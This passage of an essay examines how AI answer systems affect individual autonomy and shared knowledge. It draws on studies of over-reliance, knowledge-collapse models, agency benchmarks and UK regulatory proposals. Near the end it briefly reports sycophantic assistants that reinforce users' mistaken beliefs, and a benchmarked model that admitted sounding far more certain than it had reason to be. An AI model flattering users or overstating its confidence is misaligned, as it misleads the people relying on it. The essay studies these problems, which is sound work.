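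A perfect adviser doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because the better the advice, the less reason she has to keep up any other way of finding a flat. The Cosmos Institute makes the related point that people who have spent years in the habit of deferring to a good Choice Engine will be the least able to notice when it turns bad.

For Pettit, power dominates people only when nothing keeps it in check. A plumber or dentist could cheat a customer without dominating her, because she can sue the plumber and the dentist could lose a licence. Some checks apply to answer systems too. The law limits deception, rival companies give different recommendations, and people can still use listings sites. For now, a woman looking for one flat can leave her assistant with a few clicks, so it would be an exaggeration to say the company dominates her.

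Her position would be worse if the listings sites closed because nobody visited them, or if every assistant ran on one of two or three models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the second possibility for knowledge in general. When a few language models become the main way people get information, the power to decide which knowledge spreads moves to a few institutions, many of them private companies. That could happen even if none of them misused this power.

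### What people lose together

The renter once ruled out an agency because tenants had complained about it on a forum. Those tenants posted because they expected other renters to read their complaints. If renters get their answers from assistants, fewer of them will visit the forum, and tenants may stop posting. Each renter who skips the forum saves time and does almost no harm to anyone else, but if enough renters skip it, the assistant could have no tenant complaints to draw on.

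Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the first step of this process for Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but didn't start doing so in the European Union until 2025. The researchers compared search engine visits to the English and German versions of about half a million articles, and to the English and French versions of slightly more, between December 2023 and December 2024. After May, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

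About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if Americans accounted for the whole fall, their visits would have dropped by roughly 13%. But the estimate assumes that without AI Overviews, visits to the English articles would have followed the same trend as visits to the others. OpenAI also began offering GPT-4o to free users in May 2024, and if English speakers took it up faster, that could explain part of the gap. The researchers calculate that small departures from the common trend wouldn't overturn the result, but larger ones could.

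Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that fewer visits don't prove that people are worse off, since readers may have got what they needed faster. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but it does need volunteers. Earlier research suggests that a larger audience encourages them to write, though Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan didn't measure whether editing fell. Not all sites lose, either. The paper cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities got more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

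Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to work out how far this could go. In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how to spot damp or which agencies keep deposits, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as which flat suits a particular renter, concerns one person's situation and is worthless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to the general stock. But each person's contribution is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

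AI gives people context-specific recommendations, so they make less effort. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to the general stock. If X is the stock today, measured by how precisely people know the general facts, then the stock in the next period is given by

1/X(next) = 1/(X + kE) + Σ²

Here E is everyone's total effort, k is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. New agencies open and old warnings go out of date, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it. A smaller stock also makes effort less rewarding, because knowing what you need from a flat is less useful if you know nothing about flats.

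Whether knowledge disappears completely depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. Each time the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter, and the effort people choose falls by more than that if ε is above 4.

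- If ε is 2, the effort people make falls only by half. It eventually exceeds what is needed, and the stock stops shrinking.
- If ε is 6, the effort people make falls to an eighth. Once it is too low it stays too low, and the stock shrinks towards nothing.

Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of general knowledge but can't wipe it out. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once AI is accurate enough, every society does. Under a technical assumption, long-run welfare in both cases may rise at first as AI becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls.

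Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when people are extremely good at pooling what they learn, the best level of AI accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the level that causes collapse. They note that this keeps society away from collapse. But by their formula the fraction is always more than four fifths, so a society aiming for the best level would have little room for error.

The model is a warning about what could happen rather than a forecast. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues didn't measure the elasticity on which their main result depends, and argues that their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is getting harder to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins, and when they extend the model to let AI generate some general knowledge, the collapse is no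 longer total. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in a given period of the model is identical and that generations don't overlap. In real societies, older people can pass on what they learned before AI, which Robbins thinks would change the results.

Other models reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, assumes that AI tends to produce the most typical views and leave out unusual ones. People can pay full price for traditional learning or get AI's version at a discount. In the standard version of the model, a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), the harm arises because AI systems get worse as they train on one another's output. Everyone can end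 up worse off, even though each person is doing what is best for themselves by using AI.

People might avoid this outcome by checking for themselves after an answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses a model by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, an older result in which copying spreads through a population without making it any better off. In the model, AI doesn't remove the paradox, but the paradox disappears if people who copied a bad answer then learn for themselves. The renter, for example, would discover that Mill Lane is damp, find her next flat herself and tell the forum what happened.

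The forum's kind of knowledge may be more at risk than knowledge of proteins. An AI system might discover a protein without help from tenants, but it can't find out that an agency kept somebody's deposit unless somebody says so. Local sources may also be hard to replace. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show mathematically in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialized local systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate about at least one thing.

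This collective argument doesn't depend on Mill, Frankfurt or Christman. Someone who thinks autonomy is overrated can still care whether assistants will have any true information to draw on in ten years. But protecting shared knowledge can conflict with what is best for the person asking. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions, and recommends investing instead in the institutions that collect and check human knowledge. The renter would surely agree, since she could fairly complain about a company that deliberately gave her a worse flat to get her to post about it.

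## Systems designed to support search and deliberation

A company can get a renter to think for herself without making its advice worse, by changing what comes with the advice or when it arrives. It can also test such a change to find out why direct answers cause trouble. If the cause is that people stop comparing options or considering reasons, a design that restores that step should lead to better choices.

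*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds on questions with right answers, because that lets them count mistakes. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) argues that research on reliance needs to extend to subjective, personal questions. Until it does, the trials are much better evidence of whether a design would help the renter notice a wrong rent figure than of whether it would help her notice that she wants a balcony.

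### Links, warnings and marks of doubt

Source links are the easiest remedy to add, but few people click on them, and adding them to summaries didn't restore the depth of learning in Melumad and Yun's experiments. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that references may even make things worse, because they suggest that the system has already done the checking. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

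Attaching a link to each claim would at least make checking quicker. The renter could click on "quiet street" and see that the phrase came from the landlord's own listing. This helps only if she clicks and the page supports the claim. Xu and colleagues audited Google's summaries and found that the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine.

A system can warn users about its advice without requiring a click. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people in the United States answered hard logic questions from a law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers deliberately made half the advice wrong. One group got plain advice, a second got the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw advice with the words the model was least sure of marked in red or pink. The fourth group got an argument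 that supported an answer without stating it.

| Type of advice | Switched to good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

These figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people significantly better at resisting bad advice, but also seemed to put some people off good advice. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. It's hard to put much weight on this result because the reminder had no such benefit when people estimated quantities, such as a number of chickpeas. None of the changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

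All three made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate, perhaps partly because it marked uncertainty about the next word, which can be high when uncertainty about the fact is low, and vice versa. The red figures in Spatharioti and colleagues' SUV experiment worked better, perhaps because they marked specific numbers that people could look up again. For the renter, the most useful mark would probably be a note that tenants disagree about the noise, since that would give her a reason to ask what they disagree about.

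### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a bigger change called evaluative AI. The system can rule out unlikely options and suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The user picks an option to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against it. If the renter said she was leaning towards Mill Lane, the assistant would tell her about the short commute and the dark living room, then give the pros and cons of any other flat she asked about.

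One trial found that it helped to show people the evidence for and against each option without a prediction. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw an AI system's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the system's predictions were wrong for half of them.

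When the system was wrong, people who saw its prediction agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw only the evidence. When the system was right, people who saw its prediction disagreed with it 18% of the time, compared with 24% for the evidence group. Overall, the evidence group gave slightly more accurate probability estimates and took no longer than the group that saw the prediction.

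The value of that trade depends on how often the system is right. Showing evidence instead of a prediction prevented at most 21 errors per 100 wrong predictions and caused about 7 per 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same, it would prevent as many errors as it caused when the system was right about 76% of the time. Above that, people would get more answers right with the plain prediction. Many current systems are right far more often than that on factual questions. But an assistant that doesn't know how much the renter cares about light may do much worse at naming the best flat for her, so evaluative AI may suit her choice of flat better than questions about train times.

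Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people see evidence for and against an answer. He had 375 people in Germany use details such as age and education to estimate how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People who got a plain recommendation scored 0.173, people without AI 0.200, and people who could click to see the evidence 0.230, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The evidence group took about 52 seconds per person, compared with 41 for the recommendation group.

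Kornowicz's system was right in 15 of 20 cases (75%), close to the 76% at which the benefit would disappear. His participants also had to click to see the evidence, and 37% of them didn't always do so. In the house-price trial, the evidence was on the screen from the start.

More worryingly for Miller, the evidence didn't seem to give people more reasons. When they described how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Some people in the evaluative AI group may have mentioned the AI instead of the details it pointed to. But if the renter's assistant had this effect, the renter would have fewer reasons of her own than if she had just read the listings.

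Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation can. The right answer for one house was a high price, but the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw that evidence chose medium.

A system can also give an answer but explain it better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's reasoning with what a person would probably have thought. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy. The renter's assistant might say, "You'd probably pick the flat nearest the station, but the trains from the next station are faster."

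An assistant could do something similar for her priorities. In the earlier example, it could tell her that Mill Lane is the better flat only if she gives her commute more than 60% of the weight. She would still get a recommendation, but she would also know which priorities would make it wrong for her.

### Deciding first and answering questions

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this, as well as making people wait for a recommendation or ask for one. According to Kornowicz, delaying recommendations or giving them only on request reduced over-reliance but didn't improve performance compared with ordinary AI explanations.

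*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested 130 participants on two famous puzzles and found that they did best when ChatGPT became available only after they had a chance to answer alone. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who had a chance to answer before using ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for those who had it from the start and 33% for those without AI.

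ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so this study did not test over-reliance. People's main mistake was to ignore ChatGPT. The 41 people who had it from the start used only 26 of the ready-made prompts between them, while the 39 who could answer first used 52. Trying a puzzle first apparently made people more curious about the answer, or less sure of their own. The people who could answer first also saw each puzzle twice, which gave them more time to think.

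Committing first could backfire when someone is choosing a flat. According to the theory behind the experiment, people who notice a conflict with their first answer may reconsider it or just think up better arguments for it. A puzzle has a right answer that can persuade them to change their minds, but a renter who has said she wants a short commute might just defend that preference, even though she formed it before seeing any flats.

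People can also easily mistake the feeling of thinking harder for actually doing so. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people using AI for writing tasks reported thinking more critically with several such interventions than with none. But these were self-ratings, which studies of learning have found to be unreliable.

An assistant can also turn its explanation into a question. Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people spotted more logically flawed statements when an AI asked them whether the conclusion followed than when it told them whether it did. Study modes, such as the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025, similarly use questions and hints. Experiments on hints in education have had mixed results, and none of those covered here tested these commercial modes. A student can also switch to an ordinary chat and ask for the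 answer, so the modes mainly help people who already want to do the work.

### Koralus's philosophy tutor

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes that AI assistants should mainly offer questions. He argues that modern life involves more decisions than people can handle well alone, but that if they let AI systems frame those decisions, they may end up living by someone else's priorities. His solution is an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions but doesn't try to persuade them of the tutor's own view.

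Koralus thinks that a change of mind is your own if it comes from taking a question seriously, even if somebody else asked it. He calls the aim erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if you would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. He gives the example of someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables, but orders something else for fear of missing out because the delivery app displays what is most popular. That fear wouldn't survive much reflection, so the choice isn't in equilibrium.

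People can't consider every question, and Koralus doesn't think they need to. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't wonder whether there are lovelier friends at another table. Over time, communities work out which questions matter for a given kind of decision. Koralus calls such a set of questions an "inquiry complex". Experienced tenants, for instance, know to ask about damp, noise and who holds the deposit. An assistant would draw on the inquiry complexes its user had chosen.

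This is why he wants control to be decentralized. Users would own and configure their assistants, with strong privacy. Different assistants and sets of questions would compete. If one company chose everyone's questions, a mistake in its list would affect everyone, and people would have fewer chances to discover it by doing things differently.

The main difficulty is that questions can steer people too. In Banchio and colleagues' model, the order of the questions alone can determine which flat the renter gets. Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate people, and says that the assistant must itself aim at the truth. The renter's choice of Mill Lane does fail his standard, because she would give it up if asked "What about the one with the balcony?" But someone still has to include that question in the list. Letting users choose the list helps those who know what a good one looks like, but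 a newcomer to the city doesn't know this.

Koralus hasn't tested the proposal on users. As an early sign that it is feasible, he cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment shows that AI can change people's minds for a long time, but not that people would keep their new beliefs after considering further questions.

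A direct test would randomly assign people looking for a flat to an assistant that asks questions, an assistant that recommends a flat, or a page of listings. Before they signed anything, an interviewer would raise relevant questions that neither assistant had asked. If Koralus is right, the people who used the questioning assistant should change their choices least.

Renters might also hold firm out of stubbornness, so the interviewer should include something that ought to change anyone's mind, such as serious damp. The researchers should try two lists of questions, written by different people. If similar renters ended up in different flats depending on the list, the lists would be partly determining their choices. The researchers should also record how many people gave up before the questions ended.

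Even a good result wouldn't support the case for decentralization, which concerns whole societies. To test that case, researchers would need to compare groups that share one list with groups that use many, and see which cope better with a change such as a new rental scam.

### What companies promise and what benchmarks find

Anthropic and OpenAI already say they want some of this. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI says that the assistant should help users without trying to influence them, and forbids it to steer them in pursuit of the assistant's own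 agenda.

Neither rule would settle the renter's case. If using an assistant has led her to prefer ready-made answers, she may well endorse relying on it. And an assistant can fail to mention the balcony without having an agenda.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI assistants on six behaviours in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used AI to help write 500 test messages for each behaviour, and had another model mark the replies. On one behaviour, leaving important life decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

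Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, on respecting unusual values. In these tests, a user might care enough about palindromes to give up money for them, and the assistant lost marks if it steered the user back towards the money. So the models most likely to leave a decision to the user were also the most likely to argue with an eccentric user's wishes. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a leaderboard, and these models are all now old.

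*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. It measured how often the models did helpful things and how often they avoided harmful ones. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Tests | Did the helpful thing | Avoided the harmful thing |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 68.7% | 53.1% |
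| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Giving information that leaves the decision to the user | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest overall scores (75.1% and 68.4%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest (59.2% and 29.8%). The researchers used the models through APIs, which don't include the companies' learning modes, so students who use those modes may get better help.

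The scores also depend on a debatable view of what helps people. In one conversation, a user asked Terra whether to move away for a better job. Terra offered a way to compare the two jobs and asked some questions. When the frustrated user demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers treat this as taking over the user's decision. But refusing to give a verdict to an adult who has repeatedly asked for one can be paternalistic. Terra's clearer mistake, which it later admitted, was sounding far more certain than it had reason to be.

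Human experts sometimes disagreed on how to mark the conversations. When several experts reviewed the same conversation, the automated judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. No benchmark with simulated users can show whether the models that score well help real people choose better or more independently.

### When a plain answer is better

Most of these designs require extra work from the user. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. That preference is often justified. If the renter asks for the legal limit on a deposit, she should get the figure and a link to the law without having to answer questions about her priorities.

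For choices, a rough rule is that an extra step is worthwhile if

p × d × t > c

Here p is the chance that the extra step would change her choice, d is how much better the new choice would be for each month she lives with it, t is the number of months before she could easily undo the choice, and c is the burden of the step. The first three correspond to how unsettled her preferences are, how much is at stake and how hard the choice is to reverse.

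In the earlier example, viewing both flats changed the renter's weights, and under the new weights the flat with the balcony was worth 2 points more than Mill Lane. Suppose the chance of this happening was one in four, she had to sign a 12-month lease, and viewing the flats was as much of a burden as losing 1 point for a month.

- With these numbers, viewing both is worth 0.25 × 2 × 12 = 6, so she should do it.
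- If she could leave after a month, it would be worth only 0.5, and she might as well try Mill Lane.
- If she had rented for years and had only a 2% chance of changing her mind, it would be worth 0.48, and she should take the recommendation.

An extra step isn't worthwhile for someone choosing washing-up liquid, because d is tiny, or for someone leaving a violent partner, because delay is dangerous and c is therefore very large.

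The numbers are invented, and an assistant would have to guess p, though it could ask whether she has rented in the city before. The rule also assumes that her choice should be judged by her later weights. If she constructs those weights during the viewings, there may be no fact about how much she gained, and it would be better to ask whether she would want to settle something this important without looking. Either way, the rule should decide only what the assistant offers first, and the assistant should still choose for her if she asks it to.

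### Harm before anyone acts

Companies have little commercial reason to adopt designs that users find less helpful, so some people look to the law. The Open Data Institute (ODI) argues that existing law mostly doesn't cover the harm that answer systems cause, because it happens while people are forming their beliefs. Rules on financial advice, for example, apply once someone has given bad advice, but an assistant that keeps agreeing with a user's mistaken ideas about money may cause harm long before that.

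According to ODI, the UK's Online Safety Act deals with physical and psychological injury, and doesn't cover an answer system that operates independently of a regulated platform. ODI also says the UK's data protection rules on automated decisions apply only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, which a single wrong answer rarely has. In its reading, the EU's Digital Markets Act is about competition and commercial conduct, and the Digital Services Act largely leaves out conversations between one person and a chatbot. ODI doesn't discuss the EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques, which could apply to the most harmful of these cases.

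ODI applies a reported error rate of one in ten to Google's five trillion searches a year and gets tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes every search produces an AI answer. If only about 14% do, as Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, the figure is nearer 8 million an hour. That is still a lot, though most of the errors are probably about things that don't matter much.

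ODI suggests starting with shared benchmarks to give regulators evidence. It would then have companies assess the risk of sycophancy and report to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, with independent audits. Companies might also have to show that they prevent "systematic belief reinforcement". On critical topics such as elections and public health emergencies, they might have to present a range of views, much as British broadcasters do.

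A duty to test for sycophancy seems the most workable of these, because a regulator can check whether a company ran the tests without ruling on what anyone should believe. A duty to prevent belief reinforcement is harder to defend as written, since an assistant should reinforce true beliefs. A duty to present a range of views on elections would not help the renter, because her flat would not count as a critical topic. An answer that shows her only Mill Lane can be accurate, free of flattery and legal.
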